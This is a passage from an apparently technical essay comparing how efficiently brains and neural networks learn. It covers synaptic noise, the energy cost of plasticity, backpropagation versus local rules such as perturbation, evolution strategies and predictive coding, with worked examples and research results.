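But engineers can copy a useful limit. Mixture-of-experts networks, for example, use only some of their parameters for each token. *Beyond scaling* compares them with primate brains, in which a smaller fraction of neurons keeps long-range connections as the brain gets bigger. Engineers can also drop a restriction that doesn't help, whereas a brain can't escape its limited energy supply. So even if scarcity explains why brains are efficient, machines won't necessarily always be less efficient.

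### About a hundred steps per decision

People can recognize a complex image in between 100 milliseconds and a second. Each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, because a neuron has to receive a few spikes before it fires. That leaves time for between a dozen and a hundred steps. A 1-gigahertz processor completes 100 million cycles in 100 milliseconds.

Speed alone doesn't affect the multiplier, because running a program a million times faster doesn't change the number of operations it performs. Byrnes says speed also allows methods with many sequential steps, but this matters only if those methods take fewer operations overall.

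For example, to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names, a program can compare it with the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A circuit that has to finish in one step needs a million comparisons at once. Having to answer quickly can therefore greatly increase the number of operations. A brain with time for a hundred steps could still do the 20-step search, but it couldn't use methods that need thousands of steps before an animal must act.

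Current networks make little use of their advantage in serial speed. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers, which is about as many steps as a quick human decision takes. Its training also had fewer sequential steps than a childhood. OpenAI used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens took roughly 100,000 updates. Each update went through 96 layers forward and 96 back, for a total of about 20 million layers in sequence. A brain has time for 1e11 steps of 10 milliseconds in 1e9 seconds. Fast serial hardware may make better learning algorithms possible, but it doesn't explain much about how gradient-trained networks learn now.

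### Failed signals and coarse weights

A spike that reaches a synapse often has no effect. The standard energy budget for rat grey matter assumes a 25% chance that a spike releases any chemical signal at a given synapse. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* notes that a low release probability makes sense when energy is the limiting factor, so the failures may not be wasted operations.

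Averaging removes much of the noise. Levy and Calvert estimate that a cortical neuron needs roughly 2,000 to 2,500 successful transmissions to fire. If 10,000 spikes arrive and each has an independent 25% chance of getting through, the expected number of successes is 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 43, or less than 2%. Real failures may not be independent, and synapses differ in strength, so this is only a rough guide. This reliability requires many synapses, because halving the relative noise takes four times as many signals. If a program could get the same answer from a few precise inputs, it would need far fewer operations.

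Noise can also help a learner. Engineers sometimes train networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units for each example. The network can't rely too heavily on any one unit, so it is less likely to memorize accidental features of its training data. This makes dropout a regularizer, a technique that helps a network do well on new examples. Synaptic failures might similarly help a brain, which must adjust a vast number of synapses from limited experience.

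Even if they do, the benefit is in sample efficiency, and it may require more computation, since training with dropout usually takes longer. van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, tried a related method that allowed only a random set of connections to change on each example. This slowed learning and saved no energy. But they blocked changes to weights, not signals, and stopped training once the network could recognize 95% of handwritten digits in a validation set. Their result is therefore little evidence about whether noise helps when examples are scarce.

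Synapses are also imprecise, with about 26 distinguishable strengths on the 4.7-bit estimate. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues in detail that the brain is close to its physical limits, and explains why extra precision takes more energy. An analog device represents a value with many charge carriers, such as ions, whose random behaviour makes the total noisy. Doubling the number of distinguishable levels takes about four times as many carriers. Cannell estimates that a multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 carriers.

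Low precision therefore saves a lot of energy but no FLOP, because a coarse multiplication counts the same as a precise one. Low precision could make learning harder, since a single step of gradient descent usually changes a weight by much less than a twenty-sixth of its range. But Cannell cites research in which artificial networks needed about 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. That is close to the measured precision of synapses, so their low precision may not hinder learning much.

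### What it costs to change a synapse

Learning takes energy too. In one experiment, researchers trained fruit flies in a way that produces long-term memories and then stopped feeding them. They died about 20% sooner than untrained flies. In *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, Li and van Rossum (2020) asked how much energy it would take to learn many things instead of one.

They began with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes, and assumed that the energy needed to change a synapse is proportional to the size of the change, in either direction. Learning one pattern partly undoes the changes made for another, so the weights wander back and forth before they reach a solution. The minimum energy is what it would take to move each weight straight to its final value. For P patterns and N synapses, Li and van Rossum derived

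energy used ÷ minimum energy ≈ √(πP) ÷ (2 − P/N).

With 1,000 synapses and 1,900 patterns, the formula gives about 770, and the reported figure is about 900. In a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits by backpropagation, the ratio was at least 20.

These ratios don't estimate wasted computation. A learner must work out the right weights before it can move straight to them, and working them out is the computational part of learning. Li and van Rossum's remedy, synaptic caching, doesn't remove that computation. Each synapse first stores its changes in a temporary form that uses little energy. When the temporary change exceeds a threshold, the neuron makes the accumulated changes permanent. Opposite changes cancel before the neuron uses energy to make them permanent, and in the ideal case the energy falls to the minimum.

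Temporary changes fade, however. With a high threshold, the neuron makes fewer energy-intensive permanent changes but can lose some of what it has learned before storing it permanently. In some of the simulations, the setting that saved the most energy made learning take longer. Each extra pass over the patterns requires more computation, so in those cases the brain would use less energy but more FLOP. When temporary storage used a lot of energy, the best threshold was lower, and learning could even be faster than without any fading.

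Van Rossum and Pache found another way to save energy. Standard backpropagation changes every synapse on every example, even in a network much larger than its task requires. Extrapolating from small networks, they estimated that backpropagation in a macaque's primary visual cortex, which has around 300 billion synapses, would make about 100,000 times as many synaptic changes as necessary. Changing only the synapses with the largest proposed updates avoided most of the changes and slowed learning only slightly, but the program still had to calculate every proposed update to find the largest. Choosing a fixed set of changeable synapses in advance would avoid this, but it reduced the final accuracy in a small network.

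It isn't clear how strongly these energy demands have shaped the brain. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* estimates that long-term plasticity usually takes at most 1–10% as much energy as electrical signalling. *Brain Power*, a commentary on Levy and Calvert's work, reports their much higher estimate that 27% of the cortex's power goes to processes associated with forming synapses, including growth and making new membrane. The two figures cover different processes, so they don't directly contradict each other.

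Learning can also save energy later. *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* measured glucose use in the neurons of freely moving mice and found that task-related use fell as the mice learned the task and rose again when they had to relearn it. This fits the idea that brains find ways to do familiar things with less energy, but glucose use doesn't show how many operations the neurons performed, or how many it took to learn the task.

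### Is the brain close to its limits?

Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres and around 10 billion moments of experience. Sending a bit along a wire takes at least a certain amount of energy per nanometre, and from this he calculates that the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. He calculates about the same range for its synapses. He estimates that the brain runs on about 10 watts, so he places it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

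Levy and Calvert, by contrast, found that a neuron uses about 1e8 times as much energy per bit of computation as the theoretical minimum. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Levy and Calvert count the information in a neuron's output about its inputs, while Cannell also counts the energy needed to carry signals along every stretch of wire and to multiply with a certain precision. A talk partly supports him. Neurons have been measured to use at least a million times the simple thermal bound to transmit signals to each other, but *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation* argues that this makes sense once one includes the need to overcome random thermal motion. Critics also object that the heat from a wire's electrical resistance isn't the heat that Landauer's principle describes.

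This physics doesn't determine the multiplier, but Cannell also argues that the brain's algorithms are close to optimal. He points out that the brain recognizes images in very few steps, and that networks trained on natural images develop early layers like those in the visual cortex. This similarity is good evidence that both systems find useful features, but it doesn't show how many operations either system needed to find them.

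Cannell's comparison with game-playing programs has a similar gap and an arithmetic error. He estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But he counts 100,000 updates of about 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions instead of 400 million. Corrected, his method gives about 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's total. AlphaZero also evaluates at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a professional, so Cannell infers that the brain learns more from each one, and the correction strengthens that inference. But as he acknowledges, AlphaZero's network is tiny compared with a brain, so each evaluation takes far less computation, and the brain could still learn less per FLOP.

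Cannell predicts that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model in a month or less, as a population of about 1,000 agents on about as many graphics chips. He treats one such chip as roughly equal to a brain in computing rate. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, 1,000 chips perform about 2.6e24 FLOP in a month, which implies a multiplier of about 3 or less. This is far below Cotra's 1,000, but like Byrnes's estimate, it applies to a machine that runs the brain's own algorithm.

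A brain that is optimal for 10 watts also needn't be optimal for a machine with a different power budget. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader considered a vision method that takes 1,000 sequential steps per image, and argued that evolution wouldn't have found it because brains are too slow. Cannell replied that parallel algorithms tend to need only slightly more computation than serial ones, and that simple comparisons leave out the energy needed to fetch data from distant memory. That is a good reason to doubt that a serial method would use less energy. But the multiplier doesn't count fetching data, so a method that needs fewer operations would lower the multiplier even if it used more energy than a brain.

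## How errors reach the right connections: exact gradients and local rules

Backpropagation solves credit assignment exactly and with little computation, but brains probably have to rely on an approximation. If so, they would learn less per operation, which would lower the multiplier. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the learning rules brains might use range from nearly as good as backpropagation to billions of times slower in a large network.

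### One mistake in a small network

Suppose a network has three layers: two inputs, two hidden neurons between input and output, and one output neuron. The inputs are 1 and 2. Hidden neuron A has weights of 0.5 and 0.25, so its activity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Hidden neuron B has weights of 1 and 0.5, so its activity is 2. The output neuron multiplies A's activity by 3 and B's by −1, and its output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. That completes the forward pass. (Most networks also apply a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which would change nothing here.)

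The output was 1, but the correct output was 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2 and its slope with respect to the output is 1 − 3 = −2. Raising the output by a small amount would therefore lower the loss by about twice that amount.

The backward pass uses the chain rule from calculus, which says that a weight's effect on the loss is the product of the effects along the path between them. If A's first weight goes up a little, A's activity goes up by the same amount, because the input is 1. The output then goes up by three times that amount, and the loss falls by twice the rise in the output:

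gradient for A's first weight = −2 × 3 × 1 = −6.

A direct check gives the same result. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 1.03 and lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.94.

For A's second weight, the input is 2 and the gradient is −2 × 3 × 2 = −12. Both calculations contain −2 × 3 = −6, which is A's error signal, so the program calculates it once and reuses it for every weight leading into A. B's error signal is −2 × −1 = 2, which is positive because more activity in B would make the output worse. In a deeper network, the program would use the signals for A and B to calculate those of the layer before, and so on back to the input.

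This reuse keeps the backward pass to about twice the computation of the forward pass, however many weights there are. For each weight, one multiplication carries the error further back and another gives the gradient. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would instead take 175 billion extra forward passes to get one gradient for GPT-3.

### Why neurons seem unable to do this

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later became a neuroscientist, wrote in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* gives the main reasons, which the small network illustrates.

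A's error signal is −2 multiplied by 3, where 3 is the strength of the connection from A to the output neuron. Chemical synapses, the usual kind, carry signals one way, so the error would have to come back through a different synapse. That synapse would need to match the strength of the first, even as both changed, but a neuron can use only its own synaptic weights, not another neuron's. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

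The error signals were −6 and 2, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of times. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but the average cortical neuron fires less than once a second, so its rate can't fall much.

Backpropagation also has separate phases, so neuron A's output has to represent its activity during the forward pass and its error during the backward pass. The neurons it connects to have to treat these two signals differently. Werfel, Xie and Seung add in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* that learning a sequence of movements this way would require running backwards in time.

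The gradient for a weight also depends on the input it received during the forward pass, so each synapse needs some record of that input until the error arrives. If each layer takes 10 milliseconds, a signal takes 100 milliseconds to cross ten layers, and the error takes another 100 to come back. By then, new sights and sounds have reached the early layers. A computer keeps the old activities in memory and delays the next input.

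These objections apply to the textbook procedure, and a brain might still follow the gradient in some other way. Konrad Kording and, separately, Blake Richards have built models around pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, which have two sets of dendrites. In these models, one set receives the forward signals and the other the errors, so a neuron can handle both at once.

### Trying random changes

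The simplest alternative needs no error signals. The learner changes all its weights slightly at random. It keeps the change if it then does better and makes the opposite change if not. Each synapse needs only its own random change and one number shared by the whole network. A brain could plausibly broadcast such a number with dopamine, which it releases widely when an action turns out better than expected.

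Werfel and colleagues write this rule, called weight perturbation, as

change in weight i = −(η ÷ σ²) × (E′ − E) × ψᵢ.

Here ψᵢ is the random change to weight i, σ is the standard deviation of those changes, E is the error without the changes, E′ is the error with them, and η sets the step size.

To see why this works, call the exact gradients of the d weights g₁ to g_d. For small changes,

E′ − E ≈ g₁ψ₁ + g₂ψ₂ + … + g_dψ_d.

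Multiplying by ψ₁ gives g₁ψ₁², plus a product such as g₂ψ₂ψ₁ for each of the other weights. Over many trials, ψ₁² averages σ² and the other products average zero, because the random changes are independent. So the rule follows the exact gradient on average, but on any single trial the estimate for weight 1 also contains d − 1 noise terms from the other weights.

If the random changes follow a bell curve, the variance of the estimate, summed over all the weights, is

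(d + 1) × (length of the exact gradient)².

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of perturbation methods for large models, gives the same factor for a single weight matrix. Averaging over n separate trials divides the variance by n, so it takes about d trials to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

A learner can reduce d by perturbing neurons instead of weights. Node perturbation adds a random change to each neuron's output and multiplies that change by the activity arriving at each synapse. Because this activity is available at the synapse, the last step of the chain rule is exact, and the learner only has to estimate each neuron's error signal.

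Werfel and colleagues worked out how fast each rule learns in a single layer with N inputs and M outputs, trained on random examples to copy another network. At the best step size, each example removes a fraction 1/N of the remaining error with the exact gradient, 1/(MN) with node perturbation and 1/(MN²) with weight perturbation. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the layer has a million weights but only a thousand output neurons:

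| Rule | Numbers perturbed | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0 | about 700 |
| Node perturbation | 1,000 | about 700,000 |
| Weight perturbation | 1,000,000 | about 700 million |

All three rules take a few million FLOP per example, so the slowdown applies to computation almost as much as to data.

If the same scaling held for a whole brain, learning by perturbing its 100 billion neurons would be 100 billion times slower than learning with exact gradients. A person has only about a billion seconds to grow up, so either brains use a better rule or the formula greatly overstates the slowdown.

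Werfel and colleagues give some reasons to think that their calculation overstates how much learning slows without exact gradients. They describe it as a kind of worst case, in which every direction matters equally, and the 2005 journal version of *Learning curves* warns that the results depend on the inputs and on what the network has to learn. The slowdown also comes entirely from the need for smaller steps. When the steps are tiny, random movement at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect on the error, so all three rules learn equally fast. Werfel and colleagues showed this in a two-layer network with ten units per layer. The three learning curves matched at a step size of 0.0004, but weight perturbation failed to reach a low error at ten times that size, and node perturbation failed too at a hundred times. A brain that had to learn in small steps for some other reason would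 therefore lose less by lacking exact gradients.

### Rules between the two extremes

Researchers have proposed several rules that send back more than a single number but avoid some of what makes backpropagation implausible in a brain.

| Rule | What travels back | Extra computation compared with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | The error, through fixed random weights | None per example, but more examples |
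| Target propagation | A desired activity for each layer | Training a second set of weights |
| Predictive coding | Differences between predicted and actual activity | Many rounds of settling per example |
| Equilibrium propagation | A nudge that spreads through ordinary connections | Settling twice per example |

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind and his colleagues published in 2016, removes the need for matching weights. Suppose the random feedback weights in the small network are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. The output error of −2 then reaches A as −1 and B as −4. The exact signals were −6 and 2, so B's has the wrong sign, and B becomes more active when it should become less active. But the output neuron also learns. Its gradient for the connection from B is the error times B's activity, or −2 × 2 = −4, so gradient descent raises that weight from −1 and keeps raising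 it while the output is too low. Once the weight is above zero, more activity in B raises the output, so the random feedback has the right sign. The forward weights have then aligned with the feedback weights. Until they do, many updates are poor, which explains Quanta Magazine's report that large, deep networks need much more data with this rule.

Target propagation gives each hidden neuron a target activity. The feedback connections learn to map a desired output back to hidden activities that would have produced it. In the small network, activities of 1.5 for both A and B would give the correct output of 3, so A should go up by 0.5 and B should go down by 0.5, the same directions as the exact gradient gives. But many other pairs of activities would also give 3, and the quality of the update depends on which pair the feedback connections have learned to produce.

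In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the differences between predicted and actual activity travel upward. The layers adjust to each other repeatedly until these differences are as small as possible. Beren Millidge, who works on the theory, has shown that with the right setup the resulting updates come very close to those of backpropagation. But the network needs several rounds of adjustment for each backward pass in backpropagation, and Millidge points out that an animal under attack wouldn't have time for 100. If each round sends signals once up and once down, 100 rounds on a computer would take about as much computation as 200 forward passes, compared with about three for backpropagation, including its own forward pass.

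Equilibrium propagation, which Yoshua Bengio's team proposed in 2017, also lets a network settle, but only twice. The network's neurons influence each other in both directions. It settles first with only the input present, then again with its output nudged towards the correct answer. The change to each synapse can be calculated by comparing the activity on either side of it in the two states. This removes the need for separate error signals, but the original version requires connections to be equally strong in both directions, so it doesn't avoid the problem of matching weights.

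O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues for a related rule in which nothing has to supply the nudge. For about 100 milliseconds, activity in the cortex reflects a prediction of what will happen next, and for the next 100 it reflects what happened. Each neuron's error is the change in its activity between the two periods, so a negative error is a fall in activity. O'Reilly objects that explicit error signals need separate populations of neurons for activity, for errors and for the difference between them, and he doubts that tissue as densely connected as the cortex could keep them separate.

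This settling takes a lot of computation in a program that recalculates every connection in every round. It adds nothing to the estimate for the brain, because the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP already covers everything the neurons do. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 2e14 FLOP in a 200-millisecond cycle, which is only about 2 FLOP per synapse if it has 1e14 synapses. Training a language model takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The multiplier depends on how good the brain's weight changes are in each cycle.

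Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience has proposed a learning rule in which attention marks the neurons responsible for an action, and a global reward signal then changes only those neurons' synapses. He estimates, fairly optimistically, that it learns two to three times slower than backpropagation. If the brain has a rule that good, exact gradients give machines only a small advantage.

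### How many directions matter

Even plain perturbation may slow learning less than the table suggests. The slowdown depends on the number of weights only if they all affect the loss about equally. If the loss curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, random movement in the flat directions does little harm, so the learner can take much bigger steps.

The effective rank measures this. It is the total curvature of the loss over all directions, divided by the curvature in the most sharply curved one. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.00001 in each of the others. The total curvature and the effective rank are then both about 11, so perturbation should be slower than exact gradients by a factor of roughly 11 instead of a million.

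Large language models gave researchers a way to test whether perturbation works at scale. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, wanted to save memory, because fine-tuning with backpropagation took up to 12 times as much of it as running the model. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower task.) Their method, MeZO, moves all the parameters a small distance ε along a random direction z, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses:

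estimated gradient = (loss at θ + εz − loss at θ − εz) ÷ 2ε × z,

where θ stands for the current parameters. The estimate takes two forward passes.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the worst-case theory predicts a slowdown by a factor of about 13 billion. On a model of that size, MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for backpropagation, and came within 1% of backpropagation's results or beat them on 7 of 11 tasks. With batches of equal size, MeZO would have used about 21 times as much computation. On a model with 350 million parameters, it ran for 100 times as many steps as backpropagation. Malladi and colleagues chose these step counts in advance, so the ratios are only rough measures of the slowdown, but there is no sign that they grow with the size of the model.

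Malladi and colleagues explain the result by a low effective rank, and prove that the slowdown then depends on the rank rather than the number of parameters. They assume the low rank because measuring it in a large model would take too much computation, but they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded within fewer than 200 dimensions. Their method worked only when a prompt made the new task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned.

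Later work used evolution strategies, which test randomly changed copies of a model and average the changes, giving more weight to those that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters using 30 copies at a time, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for models a thousand times smaller. Evolution strategies raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 31% to 67%, while the better of two reinforcement learning methods raised it to 55%.

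Qiu and colleagues showed that one noisy method can beat another, but their comparison provides little evidence about exact gradients. When the only feedback is whether a finished answer is right, reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from random trials.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that much of the need for 30 copies came from how programs score them. When the researchers stopped rescaling the scores within each population, two copies were enough to improve several models on two tasks, although they don't claim that two will always be enough.

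Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, looked at why such small populations work. In their experiments, all 30 copies often scored worse than the original model, and yet the averaged update improved it. Nearly any random step of that size loses something, because the landscape curves downward in many directions. But some copies lose less than others, and those differences still contain information about the gradient. In their mathematical model, the expected improvement from an update is roughly

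gain along the gradient − (α² ÷ 2N) × total curvature,

where α is the step size and N is now the number of copies. Adding copies shrinks only the penalty, so beyond a certain point more copies hardly help. For a 7-billion-parameter model learning small Sudoku puzzles, that point came at about 30. Each update still moved the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one, and the model got better anyway.

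*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Almost every random change in a space of billions of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the useful direction, and the irrelevant movement builds up over many updates. *Hyper-ES* therefore searches only a small space built from directions that lower the loss. For runs of a few hundred updates, the evidence favors Dailey and colleagues, who measured steady improvement despite the drift. Whether a model could keep improving despite it over a whole lifetime of learning is an open question.

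A brain doesn't begin as a trained language model, so learning from scratch is the more relevant test. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from random weights with EGGROLL, a method that makes each random change simple enough for chips to process many copies of the network together. They concluded that training from scratch needs large populations, and used up to 1,048,576 copies. Their best loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs, and the paper doesn't claim that they used equal computation. The simpler random changes don't solve the variance problem either. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the simplest kind has about 0.4% more variance than ordinary perturbation, according to the formula in *EGGROLL,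 Unrolled*.

A brain can't run copies of itself side by side, so it would have to test random changes one after another. If it could try one every 200 milliseconds, and a single trial were enough to judge each change, one update would take 6 seconds with a population of 30 and almost two and a half days with a population of 1,048,576. Perturbation could therefore be a reasonable way to adjust a skill that a brain already largely has, but it is a poor candidate for how a child first acquires most abilities. So the enormous slowdowns in the worst-case theory are a poor reason to expect a multiplier millions of times below 1.

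## How brain-like learning rules perform, and what the cortex seems to do

A rule that gives each neuron its own error signal is a better candidate than random trial and error for how a child learns. Researchers have tested several such rules against backpropagation, mostly on image classification, and their results have improved a good deal since 2018.

### Failure on ImageNet in 2018

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, and target propagation gives each layer a desired activity. Both had worked well on handwritten digits.

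Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, use the same weights at every position in a picture. There is no evidence that brains can keep many synapses identical, so Bartunov and colleagues gave each position its own weights. They chose the network designs by hand to suit target propagation, then tuned each learning rule separately by trying 60 random settings.

| Learning rule | Correct label | Correct label among the top five guesses |
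|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, shared weights | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Backpropagation, separate weights | 28.6% | 50.9% |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% | 17.5% |
| Target propagation, best version | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The gap is much larger than the one between the two backpropagation networks, so the missing error information did more harm than the loss of shared weights. Bartunov and colleagues still thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation can't work on ImageNet. Engineers had spent years finding network designs and starting weights that suit backpropagation, and nobody had done the same for the alternatives.

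They also found a likely reason for part of the failure. Target propagation starts from the correct label and works backwards to the hidden activity that should have produced it. But every photograph of a dog has the same label, so the label alone can't determine what the hidden neurons should have done for a particular photograph. On a dataset of small photographs, adding 512 extra outputs that carried more information about each picture improved the version of target propagation that uses no gradients.

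Bartunov and colleagues argue that the brain probably has a powerful general-purpose learning rule, because people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution. Poor results on photographs are therefore relevant to a theory of the brain, even though the brain has many advantages that these networks lack. If the brain used a rule that barely beats guessing on ImageNet, those advantages would have to account for much of its ability to learn.

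A follow-up, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It tested feedback connections that have the same sign as the forward connections but not the same strength. This avoids the error signals with the wrong sign that random feedback can send, but the brain would still need some way to keep the signs matched.

### Predictive coding and the factor of 100

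Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley proved in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) that once a predictive coding network has settled, the differences between predicted and actual activity can equal the error signals that backpropagation calculates. Each neuron's error is then the sum of the errors of the neurons it feeds into, with each error multiplied by the neuron's effect on the corresponding receiving neuron. If the output error is 2 and a hidden neuron connects to the output with a strength of 3, the hidden neuron's error settles at 6, the same value the chain rule gives.

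The proof requires the predictions to keep their values from the first forward pass while the errors settle. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, calls this the fixed prediction assumption. A brain would need some way to hold on to those predictions while its neurons' activity was changing.

Millidge and colleagues used a brain-like learning rule to train a convolutional network on three sets of small images, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained by backpropagation. They found the same for networks that classify names and predict the next character of Shakespeare. The networks needed 100 to 200 rounds of settling per update, each taking about as much computation as a backward pass. They estimated that the image network took roughly 100 times as much computation in total as backpropagation.

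The factor of 100 comes from one program on one kind of chip, and later programs have needed far fewer rounds. It therefore doesn't justify a multiplier of 0.01, which would assume that a brain does 100 times as much work as a machine to get the same gradient.

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, used predictive coding to train networks with up to 128 layers, with only as many rounds as there were hidden layers. They believed no one had trained such deep networks with a local rule before. Rescaling the signals made this possible by keeping them from fading or exploding as they passed through the layers. The 128-layer networks reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits after five passes through the data, and about 89% on small pictures of clothing in fewer than 15. These easy tasks need far fewer than 128 layers, so the experiment tested whether learning stays stable in deep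 networks, not how much they can learn.

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which again used ImageNet. A 10-layer convolutional network was trained by predictive coding, using the nudges of equilibrium propagation. In the best version, the network settles twice, once with the output nudged towards the correct answer and once with it nudged away. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2% of test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. On smaller datasets the two methods performed almost equally well. On a version of ImageNet with tiny images, the choice of loss function changed the error by about 19 percentage points, while the choice of learning rule changed it by about 0.1.

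Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of rounds was about the number of layers. If each round takes as much computation as two forward passes, settling twice, for ten rounds each time, takes about 40 forward passes' worth, and the remaining steps add a few more. That is roughly 14 times as much computation as backpropagation. A version that settles only once would take about 7 times as much, and its error was 14.0%. They also cite a reformulation of predictive coding that runs more than 100 times faster than the usual simulation.

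These results are compatible with those of 2018 because the conditions were different. In Kerjan and colleagues' network, errors travel back through the same weights that carry signals forward, and every position in the image uses the same weights. Bartunov and colleagues had excluded both features because a brain probably can't do either. The 2026 experiment shows that settling can deliver a good enough gradient for a hard task when the feedback weights are right, but not how a brain would get those weights.

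### Learning without a return signal

Other rules avoid sending errors back through the network. As *LocalProp* (2026) describes it, Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network processes a real example in one pass and, in the other, a false one, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer changes its own weights so that its neurons respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones.

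This takes little extra computation. Each pass needs about 2 FLOP per weight to carry the signals and another 2 to work out the weight changes, so the two passes need about 8, compared with 6 for backpropagation on one example. The weakness is that an early layer gets no information about which of its features would help later layers, so it may learn to distinguish things that don't matter for the final answer.

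Hinton called his experiments "preliminary investigations". Innocenti and colleagues include forward learning among the local methods that researchers have struggled to use for training large, deep networks. *LocalProp* is a compromise that divides a network into blocks, uses backpropagation within each block and sends no errors between blocks. This saves memory, and engineers can gain accuracy by letting errors travel across more layers, which uses more memory.

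*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of such methods, found no strictly local rule that had matched backpropagation with comparable training computation on either the full ImageNet dataset or a GPT-style language model. Its definition of "strictly local" excludes rules that send backpropagation-style error signals through the network, even through random weights. The best recent results come from methods that closely imitate backpropagation, which suggests that detailed error signals are hard to do without.

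### Changing the activity before the weights

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Yuhang Song and colleagues challenged the assumption behind all of these comparisons, that backpropagation is the best a learning rule can do. They argued that a brain first moves its neurons to the activity they should have after learning, then changes its synapses to make that activity permanent, a process they call prospective configuration. Predictive coding works this way if the outputs are held at their correct values and the fixed prediction assumption is dropped, so that the predictions are free to change.

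*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) reports that this earlier work found better learning than with backpropagation in three situations that animals often face: having little data, learning from one example at a time, and learning new things without losing old ones. The paper illustrates the reason with a network that has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs. All the weights are 1 and the input is 1, so both outputs are 1. The first output should be −1, but the second is already correct.

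Backpropagation lowers the first output's weight, and it also lowers the weight into the hidden neuron, because a less active hidden neuron would reduce the error. But the hidden neuron feeds both outputs, so the second output also falls and becomes wrong.

In predictive coding, the outputs are held at −1 and 1 while the hidden neuron settles. It settles where the sum of the squared errors is smallest, at an activity of 1/3. The second output now has an error of its own, because its correct value is 1 and the hidden neuron predicts only 1/3. Its weight therefore goes up, which makes up for part of the fall in the hidden neuron's activity. For a small step size η, the changes are:

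| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the first output (wanted) | −4η | −1.11η |
| Change in the second output (unwanted) | −2η | −0.44η |
| Unwanted change per unit of wanted change | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The advantage in this example is modest, but adjusting the step size for each layer can increase it. Oliviers and colleagues prove that in networks without nonlinear operations, the right step sizes eliminate the unwanted change when the network learns from a single training example. Here the second layer needs a step three times as large as the first layer's. Adjusting step sizes also improves backpropagation, but some unwanted change remains. Oliviers and colleagues also find that the ordinary form of predictive coding has the biggest advantage in networks that are deep, have narrow layers or have already been trained.

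Their networks were very small. The ones they trained from start to finish on artificial data had 20 neurons per layer and one to eight hidden layers. When they trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce images of handwritten digits, the versions of predictive coding reached the lowest error in fewer steps than the corresponding versions of backpropagation. They report similar results on small photographs. These results are good evidence that the effect is real but a poor guide to how large it would be in a brain.

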